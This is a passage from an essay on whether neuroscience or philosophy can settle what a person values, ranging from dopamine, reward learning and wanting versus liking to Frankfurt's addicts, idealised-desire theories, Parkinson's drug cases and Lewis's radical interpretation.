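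The dopamine signal may also be more complicated than the formula suggests. Leonard Katz, reviewing Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, points out that dopamine responds to novelty and uncertainty too. About 14 per cent of the midbrain's dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least while the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. Pober adds that some researchers doubt whether the systems Schroeder picked out compute reward at all.

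### The hungry child and the Creatures of Habit

Sinhababu grants Schroeder's claims about human brains but argues against his theory of desire using two imaginary species. The Unconditionable are born knowing everything people have to learn. Reward cannot strengthen or weaken any of their dispositions, but they pursue things, rejoice when they get them and are disappointed when they don't. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours and nothing else that resembles desire. When one of their involuntary tics happens to precede something their brains register as a reward, the tic becomes more frequent, but they never do anything to bring the reward about. Sinhababu thinks the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit have none, the reverse of what Schroeder's theory implies.

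He concludes that moving people to act and pleasing them are essential to desire, not just signs of it. A commenter on his post replied that desire might still be a natural kind, meaning a property that figures in scientific laws, even if its essence isn't hidden. Schroeder could also answer that intuitions about invented species are a poor guide to what desire is, just as they were to what water is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that Schroeder's theory of desire is the least plausible one before looking at any evidence, since nobody learns what desire is by studying reward-based learning.

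Katz's example is harder to set aside, because it concerns ordinary people. Appetite for food comes and goes, so Schroeder does not count the desire for food as intrinsic. He treats it as a means of satisfying standing, unconscious desires in the hypothalamus for the levels of blood sugar, salt and so on that the body maintains. Katz objects that these levels can hardly be all that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for their own sake. On Schroeder's account, the woman with the biscuit would also have wanted a certain concentration of glucose for its own sake, and the sweetness as a means to it. If told this, she would probably think she had learned something about her body but nothing about what she cares about.

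Katz also suspects that the argument depends on two senses of "reward". Psychologists use the word for anything that reinforces behaviour, whether or not the animal notices. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person gets for her efforts or because she deserves it, and it changes what she does next because she expects more of the same. Learning theory may well reveal the nature of reward in the psychologists' sense, but it reveals the nature of desire only if "reward" has that same sense when we say that people desire rewards.

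### Wanting and liking

Pleasure is another candidate, and it may seem closer than learning to what people care about. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine in the reward system. Since the same release helps to cause action, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. The evidence once seemed to support her view, because the reward system is active when people are enjoying themselves, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure.

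Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson tested the idea on rats in a study published in 1998. They used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons, which removed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two regions the reward system supplies. The rats stopped eating on their own and would have starved without being fed. They then put solutions into the rats' mouths and recorded their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and the depleted rats did both normally. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and that "liking", the pleasure taken in it, depends on something else.

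The rats cannot report pleasure, so a sceptic could insist that they felt nothing when they licked their lips. Their facial expressions count as evidence of liking because people already know what enjoying a taste looks like. That seems a good reason, but it means the neuroscience relies on people's ordinary familiarity with pleasure.

Experiments with salt separate wanting from past liking in a different way. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, so experimenters can give them an appetite they have never had. In a 2013 study by Mike Robinson and Berridge, one lever appeared just before a pleasant sugar solution entered the rat's mouth, and another just before a solution roughly three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to shrink away from the salt lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the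 rats' sodium. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new condition, but they rushed to the lever and gnawed it, even though they had always found the solution disgusting.

An animal that relied only on the updating rule given earlier would have avoided the lever until it tasted the salt again and revised its expectation. The rats' brains must therefore combine what they have learned about a cue with the body's current state. This fits Schroeder's account of food and salt fairly well, because a standing desire for a certain sodium level would explain why the lever became attractive. The result counts against the idea that an animal's record of rewards shows what it wants.

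*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt appetite, although shutting down the whole region weakened the motivation for salt. "Wanting" may therefore depend on dopamine there for some rewards but not others.

Wanting and liking usually coincide, and when they do, it makes little difference which one we identify with valuing. But an addict can crave a drug she no longer enjoys. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes a definition of human values for machines to use, in which values are concepts built up from situations where a person has received rewards, with feelings attached that mark how good each is. Sotala based this account on liking rather than wanting because of an intuition that the values truly important to people involve liking, while wanting without liking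 is closer to an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is sensible, but it comes from his understanding of what it is to value something, since the experiments established only that wanting and liking are distinct signals.

### Neurons that track value

If an animal's choices are consistent enough, an economist can assign each option a number so that the animal always takes the option with the higher number. This single scale is called a "common currency" because juice, sleep and safety can all be compared on it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes great excitement when neuroscientists began finding brain activity that followed such numbers, because it suggested that the scale might physically exist.

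In the best-known experiment, which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published in 2006, monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts while electrodes recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and chooses each about half the time when offered one of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to this monkey. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen juice. A cell of the last kind would respond equally whether the monkey chose one drop of grape or three of apple, though they differ in taste and volume.

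This is about as close as anyone has come to finding a valuation in the brain, and the link is more than a correlation. Later experimenters biased the monkeys' choices by stimulating the region electrically, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* presents this as evidence that the cells' activity helps cause those choices.

But the researchers first worked out the values from the monkeys' choices, and then looked for neurons that matched. They had to do it in that order because a firing rate alone doesn't show how much a monkey values an offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the cells that track offers adjust to the range of values available. A cell might add six spikes a second for each drop of juice when offers go up to three drops, but only three spikes for each drop when they go up to six. The monkeys' preferences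 between the juices stay the same, so someone who took the smaller increase for a loss of interest in juice would discover the mistake by watching what the monkeys chose.

Other results make it doubtful that the orbitofrontal cortex is the seat of value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damage to this region, or silencing it, has had conflicting effects on choice, and that similar signals appear in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* states its main finding in its title, and its introduction adds that single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex often do not encode value independently of other information.

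Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021 and argued that the brain may not compute economic values, at least by default. Brain activity can rise and fall with value without representing it. For example, an animal is likely to be more alert when more juice is at stake, so a cell that tracked alertness would appear to track value. Hayden and Niv suggested that animals might instead learn directly what to do in each situation, without first scoring the options. People do use short cuts that require no scores, such as buying the brand they recognise.

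Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, likewise deny that there is a universal scale. They propose that people compare options only with respect to a "covering value", which reflects their current goals, motivations or state. The woman could compare the biscuit with an apple for sweetness or for health, but there might be no further fact about which she values more.

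Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the older view against critics who say that many routes to action bypass value, that dissimilar psychological systems share no currency, and that a common currency can't explain well-documented irrationalities. He distinguishes a currency used in deciding from one used in learning, and a currency for options from one at a higher, "meta" level. The point about learning seems to answer much of Hayden and Niv's case. A habit may run without any comparison of values, but the process that trained it had to weigh juice against effort somehow.

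It also changes what the currency could reveal about a person. A scale used only in learning would show what shaped her, but she may have no use for it now. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada distinguishes the reward function of an agent that learns by reward from its "values". The reward function specifies the agent's aims, and the agent cannot change it by learning. "Values", in the technical sense, are predictions of how much reward each action will eventually bring, so they don't specify what matters to the agent for its own sake.

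Even the reward function may not match what people would call their values. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, whose innate sources of reward might include companionship with his father and friends and the sight of athletic skill. Through these he becomes attached to the Lions, whose victories then become rewarding in themselves. If someone asks what he values, "the Lions" is surely a better answer than a list of those innate sources, but "companionship" is a good answer too. A complete specification of his reward function would show how he came to care about both, but not which to call his value. Butlin (2021) observes in *AI alignment and human reward* that people value things in several ways, since they have desires and preferences of various kinds and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions as well.

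### Can brain data bear on preference?

Some economists think the search is misconceived. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that evidence about the brain can neither support nor refute an economic model, because such models do not describe the brain. In their usage, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that she chooses tea when she could have either. They also objected to using neuroscience to judge whether people's choices make them happy, which they considered a job for therapists.

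The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer replied in "The Case for Mindful Economics" that brain measurements can help economists predict choices and decide between theories that fit the same choices equally well. Neuroeconomists often compare the brain to a firm. Economists once treated firms as boxes that turned labour and capital into goods, and understood them better after studying the contracts and incentives inside.

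Camerer has the stronger argument about prediction. Suppose that two women always choose the biscuit, one because she loves the taste and the other because of a craving that gives her no pleasure. Their choices are identical, but they would probably respond differently to a better-tasting biscuit or to a drug that reduces craving, and a brain scan might help to tell them apart in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that their models are about those future choices, and that they can wait to observe them.

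If "prefers" just means "chooses", no scan can overturn a claim about preference, but neither can the woman's own regret. That definition is too narrow for true values because it excludes regret, and people don't ordinarily think they value everything they choose. But Camerer's reply doesn't supply a better definition. A scan that distinguishes enjoyment from craving lets us ask which of the women values biscuits, and economists who have already decided that enjoyment matters more will say it is the one who loves the taste.

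### Values as valence

In 2020 G Gordon Worley, who was studying how machines might come to share human values, proposed that values are the inputs to the process that generates people's decisions. He thought preferences were the wrong thing to study because they are patterns an observer finds in a person's actions after she has decided. His best guess was that values consist of valence, roughly the positive or negative quality of a mental state. If so, understanding values would be partly a problem for neuroscience.

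One reader of the proposal agreed that the brain plausibly computes a single measure, valence, and uses it to rate both decisions and predictions. But he denied that valence was what Worley had set out to explain. Worley had used "values" to name the things people also call preferences, tastes, intentions and so on, and these belong to a higher level of description than the inputs to a decision process. The reader also thought Worley had changed levels without noticing. In physical terms a brain causes events, but saying that it decides implies that it could have done something else, which already describes it as an agent.

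Worley replied that a category people recognise at a high level usually has machinery at lower levels, and that an account of values needs both. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that valence alone is what people value. A single measure is also poorly suited to that role. If a woman values her sister's good opinion and the survival of a dying language, valence might measure how much she values each, but it can't distinguish one value from the other. To do that, a scientist has to say what the good feeling is about, which means referring to her sister and the language.

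### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell give reward a smaller role. They propose that the brain uses reward signals as evidence about the person's values, much as it uses sights and sounds as evidence about the world. They start from the way people talk. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a certain career and then found it disappointing, as though she had been mistaken about a fact.

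Their example is a man who eats escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that the dish is good. He then learns that it is made of ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good it is. When he hears that it is also very healthy, he raises the estimate again, without any new reward. Finally, he realizes that he would be averse to having insects in his mouth whatever else he values, so his disgust is weak evidence about his values, and he partly discounts it. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass is evidence that it rained, but much weaker evidence once one knows that the sprinkler was on.

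This account handles several of the earlier cases well. It treats a craving without enjoyment as evidence that may mislead, like a faulty thermometer, and it doesn't require anyone to pick one brain signal as the value. But the eater can discount his disgust only if he assumes that his aversion to insects is not one of his values, and one reader asked how he was supposed to know that. Another reader gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. Perhaps the illness has distorted her rewards, or perhaps what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit every reward she has ever received, and the reader thought no evidence could ever settle which is right.

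Wentworth answered that some leftover uncertainty is normal in science. A physicist who estimates the temperature of a gas statistically from the speeds of its particles will still be slightly unsure of it even when she knows every speed. Likewise, two people with the same rewards might reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions, which their physiology would somehow embody.

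The comparison with temperature understates the difficulty. In a gas with many particles, little doubt remains about the temperature, and almost any reasonable starting assumption leads to nearly the same estimate. But a person who treats disgust as part of her values and one who treats it as interference may disagree about what to eat, whom to avoid and what to forbid, and more data about reward might not bring them closer. Two women could have had the same pleasure from every biscuit they ever ate, yet one could regard that pleasure as a reason to have another and the other as a nuisance.

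## Desire, endorsement and judgement as candidates

The difference between those two women is psychological, so it may look as though anyone who chooses the psychological level can simply read off what each of them values. But several psychological differences could lie behind it. One woman may have the weaker craving, or wish that she had none. She may think the pleasure too trivial to bother with, or she may know something about sugar that the other doesn't. Philosophers have based a different account of valuing on each of these possibilities:

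- On the strength account, a person values whatever she desires most strongly.
- On the endorsement account, she values whatever she wants to desire.
- On the judgement account, she values whatever she judges to be good or worth pursuing.
- On the idealised account, she values whatever she would want if she were informed and rational.

The four accounts agree about most of what people care about. A woman who loves her sister wants to see her, is glad that she wants to, thinks the visits worthwhile, and would still go if she knew more. The accounts disagree when a person is in conflict with herself, which is why philosophers who write about valuing so often use drug addicts as examples.

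### Strong desires that a person disowns

The strength account needs only one kind of mental state, and it seems to let an observer discover people's values by watching what they do. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) points out a difficulty with measuring strength this way. If the strongest desire is by definition the one a person acts on, then saying that she acted on it because it was the strongest explains nothing. It would also follow that nobody ever acts against what she values most, so the woman who breaks Monday's resolution would have shown that she never cared much about it.

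If strength is instead measured by how intense a desire feels, a strong desire can still be for something the person does not value. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. These urges may be very intense, but the mother sees no value at all in drowning her child, not even a value that her other concerns outweigh.

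A defender could reply that these urges are momentary, and that a desire's strength should be measured over months or years. This reply does not work for Watson's next two examples, in which two men may feel the same sexual desire for decades. One believes that the devil sends him his sexual inclinations, and the other has chosen celibacy because he thinks it is the most fulfilling life for him. The celibate man thinks he has given up something good for something better, whereas the first man thinks he has lost nothing. They seem to differ in what they value, and the strength of their desires does not explain the difference.

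### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. He calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. He illustrates the distinction with three addicts whose addictions have the same physiological cause and who cannot resist the drug.

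The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. He tries everything he can think of to resist the drug, and fails. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but his cases apply equally well to values. On the strength account, all three addicts value the drug. On the endorsement account, the willing addict values it, the unwilling addict values abstinence, and the wanton addict has no values in the matter. Most people would probably accept the endorsement verdict about the unwilling addict, who can intelligibly say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's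 Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts equally lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

A chemist who knew only the mechanism of addiction could not tell these men apart. A researcher would have to learn what each man prefers before she could look for that preference in his brain, as with the monkeys choosing between juices.

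In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis put the idea more briefly, saying that to value something is to desire to desire it. Frankfurt had already described a case that causes trouble for this definition. A doctor who treats addicts wants to experience a craving for their drug because he thinks this would help him treat them better. He doesn't want to act on the craving, and may even make the drug unobtainable beforehand. He desires to desire the drug, but it would be odd to say that he values taking it. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to being a better doctor. Frankfurt can point out that the doctor has no second-order volition, since he doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug.

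### The regress

Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires, so being about another desire gives them no special authority. Suppose the woman wants a biscuit but also wishes she were the sort of person who doesn't want biscuits. The wish may have come from a magazine, and if she doesn't care much whether it prevails, she is a wanton about her own second-order desires. The same doubt would apply to a third-order desire in favour of the wish, and to a fourth-order desire in favour of that one.

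Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He allows that the series has no theoretical limit, but argues that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her desires. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his wish to concentrate on his work has decided that no higher-order question remains. Watson finds this answer either lame or self-defeating. If being decisive means only refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because a person could commit herself directly to a course of action.

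In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt tried to end the regress without adding another mental act. He proposed that someone identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no active interest in changing. This does stop the regress. But a person may also lack any interest in changing because she is exhausted or has given up, and it would be strange if that could make a craving one of her values.

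Watson's objection seems right about authority, but second-order desires can still be evidence of what a person values. He suggests why they so often are. People usually begin by asking which action is most worth taking, and the reasons for taking an action are also reasons to be moved by the desire to take it. The unwilling addict thinks the drug is ruining his life, so he wants to be moved by his desire to refrain.

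### Judging something good

Watson's own account starts from that judgement. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have worked out what such a life is, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. These make up a person's valuational system, while her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, since a supposed value that never moved her would hardly be hers, but they can differ.

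Judging a desire's worth differs from endorsing it more than it may seem to. Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought. An addict who wanted to be rid of his craving only because the drug was expensive would therefore count as unwilling. Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976) distinguishes weighing desires for convenience, as when someone puts off lunch to swim first, from classing some desires as base, shallow or unworthy. Someone who classes a desire as unworthy can reject it even when satisfying it would have no drawbacks for him. The addict who objects only to the price has not rejected his desire in this way, and he might have no complaint if the drug became free.

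Judgement and endorsement can also give different results for the willing addict. He is delighted with his addiction, but he might concede when calm that it is a poor way to live. Watson would then have to conclude that the addict doesn't value the drug, even though he would act to keep his craving alive.

One difficulty is deciding which judgements count. Watson mentions people brought up to believe that divorce is wicked. They may repeat this, and feel guilty when they act against it, long after they have stopped seeing any justification for it. Watson doesn't count such attitudes as values. Michael Smith, in his part of a symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston (Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*), distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A man may know that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and not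 care at all. To embrace the norm, Smith suggests, he would very roughly have to want to answer letters that way. If this is right, the judgement account needs desire to separate the judgements that express a person's values from those she merely repeats.

But people can also lose the desire while they keep the judgement. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker, who lists tiredness, illness, apathy, despair and a feeling of futility among the conditions in which someone can see all the good they could do and lack the will to do it. Smith answers that such a person is psychologically unwell, and that a perfectly rational agent would not suffer this interference. On this view, someone who is too depressed to ring her friends can still value them, because the test is how she would respond if she were well. This moves towards the idealised account.

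The opposite case is harder for Watson. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't do it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that Huck's reluctance comes from his own good motives, although he regards it as a weakness. He seems to value Jim's freedom more than the property rights he was brought up to respect, even though he would not say so in a cool moment. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson conceded that a person can fail to value what she judges valuable.

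### What a better-informed person would want

The strength, endorsement and judgement accounts all take a person's attitudes as they are, mistakes included. Peter Railton's example of the traveller Lonnie, from "Moral Realism" (1986), shows why one might want to correct them. Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. If he had full information about his body and circumstances, and reasoned well about it, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for him.

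Physiology matters in this account because Lonnie's dehydration partly determines what he would want if he knew about it. But his cells' need for water doesn't determine what he would want unless he also wants to feel better. Somebody on a hunger strike could learn the same facts about her body and still refuse to drink.

Smith holds a related view, that what is desirable for a person to do depends on what she would desire if she were fully rational. Lewis combines idealisation with endorsement. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and he notes that this raises the questions of what conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

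In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify these corrections. Someone has good reason to charge her watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a flat battery would make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and she would no longer have that reason. The same applies to desires. If her desires only indicate her true values, it makes sense to remove her ignorance and confusion, but then something other than her desires must determine those values. If her desires themselves determine her values, it is hard to see what the corrections would correct.

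David Sobel replied in 2009 that if a person's good is grounded in her desires, that is itself a reason to idealise them. A person who wants something wants it as it really is, and a desire based on a false belief about its object is aimed at something that doesn't exist. Lonnie wants a drink that will settle his stomach, and milk won't. Another reply uses an analogy with colour. Even if whether a coat is red depends on how it looks to people, nobody judges its colour by how it looks under an orange street lamp. So facts can depend on our responses without depending on all of them. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again charged that philosophers who reduce normative facts to people's responses rarely accept every response.

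Sobel's reply works well when the information concerns means, as when Lonnie learns how to achieve his existing aim of feeling better. The reply works less well when the information would give someone a new aim. A man with no interest in opera might come to love it after ten years of lessons, but it would be strange to say that he values opera now. The lessons may be relevant to what is good for him or what he has reason to do, which are the main concerns of Railton, Sobel and Enoch, but they seem much less relevant to what he already values.

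Connie Rosati (1995) raises a further problem for views like Railton's, which she traces through Richard Brandt and John Rawls to Henry Sidgwick. On these views, a person's good is what she would want for her actual self after learning what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. Rosati doubts that anyone could learn this, because how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it, and no single character could appreciate all of those lives.

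The willing addict raises a similar difficulty. To find out what he would want if he were informed and rational, one must decide whether he is on the drug while he considers the matter. He may learn every fact about addiction and remain delighted with his own if he is on the drug, but be horrified if he isn't. His answer might therefore depend on his chemical state, which the requirement to be "informed" does not specify.

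### Gambling and dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease kills cells that supply dopamine to the parts of the brain that control movement. Doctors often treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Before 2010, doctors had reported patients who began gambling, shopping, eating or seeking sex compulsively while taking agonists, but most reports covered single cases or small samples.

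Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, studied 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected patients at random from those attending scheduled visits at movement-disorder centres in the United States and Canada, and used a semistructured interview to diagnose four disorders. The interviewers did not know which medicines each patient took. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives these rates from a conference presentation of the results:

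| Disorder | Patients taking a dopamine agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of the four | 17% | 7% |

A survey taken at one time can't prove that the drugs caused the behaviour, but other evidence also suggests that they did. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, cite clinical reports of excessive, uncharacteristic behaviour that ended after doctors stopped or reduced the drug. A Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose.

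The drug affects patients differently. About 83 per cent of the patients on agonists in Weintraub's study had none of the four disorders, and MDedge reports that the odds of having one were about twice as high among patients with a family history of gambling problems. In the Spanish study, patients with these disorders were more likely to have had one before. The drug may therefore sometimes release an inclination the patient already had. But an inclination he had resisted for forty years is not obviously a value, and his resistance may be better evidence of what he cared about.

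The rates are based on patients' behaviour, and Frankfurt's addicts all behave alike. A patient in the gambling row might be desperate to stop, might never have considered the matter, or might be happy to gamble. On the strength account, all three value gambling while they take the drug, but on the endorsement account, the first values stopping. Identifying him requires talking to the patients.

Even the conversation may not show whether a patient endorses his desire. Howard Weiss, a neurologist in Baltimore, told MDedge that patients tend to deny or play down these disorders. A man who hides his gambling losses may be ashamed of them, which suggests that he judges gambling to be bad, or he may see nothing wrong and wish that his family would leave him alone. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, which uses the unwilling addict as a model for impaired impulse control,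 describes a case from a report by Sensi and colleagues that raises the same doubt. A 64-year-old man with electrodes in his brain attacked hospital staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. That explains the outbursts, but it does not show whether he was struggling against them, like the unwilling addict, or had no view of them.

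### The patient who had to choose

Leentjens and colleagues described a still more difficult case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in a man's subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain, to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later, when he was 62, the stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, and ran up serious debts. When his doctors changed the stimulation settings, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his movement disorder grew so severe that he could not leave his bed.

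No intermediate stimulator setting gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move and look after himself. Leentjens (2017) later recalled that the margin had narrowed as the disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself tolerably well. When the stimulator was off, the doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the mania and the ward. He was legally committed in accordance with his own wishes.

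The four accounts differ on what he values. Some entries in the table depend on how he regarded his own mania.

| Account | Stimulator on | Stimulator off |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Whatever lies behind the spending and the grand ideas | Being able to move, since he accepts the psychiatric ward to get it |
| Endorsement | The same things, if he is happy to be carried along by them | Being able to move, if he wants that wish to guide his choice |
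| Judgement | Unclear, because mania gives him no cool moment in which to judge | Being able to move, which he judges to be worth the mania |
| Idealised | Whatever he would want if he were informed and rational, probably as with the stimulator off | Being able to move, if his unstimulated state counts as informed and rational |

The accounts largely agree when the stimulator is off. When it is on, he has a set of values that he lacked an hour before, according to the strength account and perhaps the endorsement account, whereas under the idealised account his unstimulated judgement still determines his values. Yet while the stimulator was off and his judgement was clear, he chose to live in a manic state in which he would lose that judgement. His choice differs from the arrangements people sometimes make, while they are well, for others to restrain them when they are ill.

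The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that the patient may have felt authentic with the stimulator on and alienated with it off. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, since it rests on her interpretation of the case and not on what the patient said. The criticism is fair, because a plainer explanation is that he did not want to spend the rest of his life in bed. His choice shows that he ranked movement above a clear mind when he could not have both, but it doesn't show that he valued anything he pursued while manic.

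His doctors had good practical reasons to ask him while he was lucid, but his lucid state may not have been neutral. Watson warns that a desire, or the influence of drugs or alcohol under which it arises, can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile and later regrets it. A man who can't turn over in bed may overrate walking for a similar reason. The stimulator changes his brain activity, but so does Parkinson's disease, and he has no state free of both from which to compare them.

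### Whether the chemical cause matters

Suppose a retired teacher begins spending his evenings in a casino. His wife concludes that he must always have liked gambling more than she realised. Then his neurologist tells her that the dopamine agonist he takes can cause compulsive gambling, and she decides that it isn't really him. Most people would probably sympathise with her change of mind, but not all four accounts support it. On the strength account, the neurologist's information makes no difference, because he wants to gamble just as much whatever the cause. On the endorsement and judgement accounts, his values depend on his own attitude to the gambling, so the information matters only if the drug has distorted that attitude too. On the idealised account, the information is one of the facts he should consider himself. If he would lose interest on learning why he gambles, he doesn't value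 gambling.

His wife can't reasonably think that the desire isn't his just because it has a chemical cause, since his affection for her has one too. So does the hunger that makes him enjoy their dinners. Watson uses hunger to show how a value can depend on an appetite without being discredited by it. People value good meals only because food appeals to them, and a world in which tasteless capsules removed hunger would have lost something of worth. Hunger arises whatever a person thinks of it, but the person can still value having it and satisfying it.

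The wife may be swayed by the fact that the gambling began with the tablets and would end without them. This is good evidence that gambling is not a long-standing concern of his, but it isn't decisive, because the same is true of some recoveries. When treatment lifts a woman's depression, she starts ringing her friends again, and she may lose interest if she stops taking her tablets, but we would still say that her interest in them is her own. On Smith's view of depression, she cared about her friends all along, and the treatment removed what was interfering.

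The two cases seem to differ in how each desire fits with everything else the person cares about. The woman's calls serve affections that she has had for years and would defend. The teacher gambles away the savings he meant for his grandchildren, and he keeps gambling whatever he thinks about them. A hypnotist or a skilful swindler could have given him a desire with the same faults without a drug. So the chemical explanation counts against the desire because it reveals how the desire relates to his other concerns, which are psychological.

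This test favours what a person already values, so it can be unfair to new interests. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 14.7 per cent of people with Parkinson's reported hobbyism, or excessive absorption in a hobby. It was more common among those taking agonists than among those who had never taken one. Imagine a patient who starts to paint while taking an agonist. He has never cared about art, so the interest fits nothing in his past. But he learns what caused it, keeps his other commitments, and can explain what he likes about mixing colours. It would be hard to deny that he values painting. If he stopped taking the drug and lost interest, we would naturally conclude that he used to value painting, much as we would say that someone who has fallen out of love used to be in love.

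People are likely to be more generous to the painter than to the gambler, perhaps partly because they approve of painting. Experiments on how people attribute a "true self" suggest that the observer's morals affect such verdicts. A pathologist who compared the two men's receptors might find no difference that would justify the extra generosity.

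## Whether complete physical knowledge would settle a person's values

A pathologist who compares two men's receptors has only a few of the physical facts about them. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who has them all. She knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, down to the charge on each particle, including his whole history and what he would have done in other circumstances. She knows nothing yet about his mind, and has to work out from these facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

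Lewis wanted to know what makes it true, given the physical facts, that Karl wants a biscuit, not how anyone could carry out such an investigation. He assumed that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they want, which is a form of supervenience. So the investigator is missing the principles that connect facts about Karl's body with facts about his desires, rather than any further fact about Karl.

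### Charity and rationality

Lewis finds these principles in what he calls the general theory of persons, the platitudes that everyone accepts about how beliefs and desires relate to what people perceive, say and do. A state of Karl's counts as a desire only if it more or less fits these platitudes. Lewis excludes specialised scientific findings from the theory because he thinks that building them into the concept of desire would change the subject. On this view, reward-based learning might turn out to be the mechanism behind Karl's desires, but it could not replace the platitudes as the test of what he desires.

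Lewis lists six constraints on an interpretation of Karl. Four mainly concern language, such as the requirement that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. The other two, Rationalization and Charity, matter most for values.

Rationalization requires the investigator to represent Karl as a rational agent. If his hand closes on a biscuit, she should attribute to him beliefs and desires that make this a good thing for his hand to do. Lewis uses decision theory to state the idea. For each action open to Karl, she multiplies how much he desires each outcome by how likely he thinks it is, and adds up the results. The action he takes should have the highest total, or tie for it.

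This constraint is far too weak by itself. Suppose Karl takes a biscuit and leaves an apple. He may like biscuits and believe this is one. But he may also hate biscuits and believe the apple is poisoned, or want to break a tooth and believe the biscuit is made of stone. Each combination makes taking the biscuit his best option, so an investigator who is free to attribute any beliefs to him can also attribute almost any desire.

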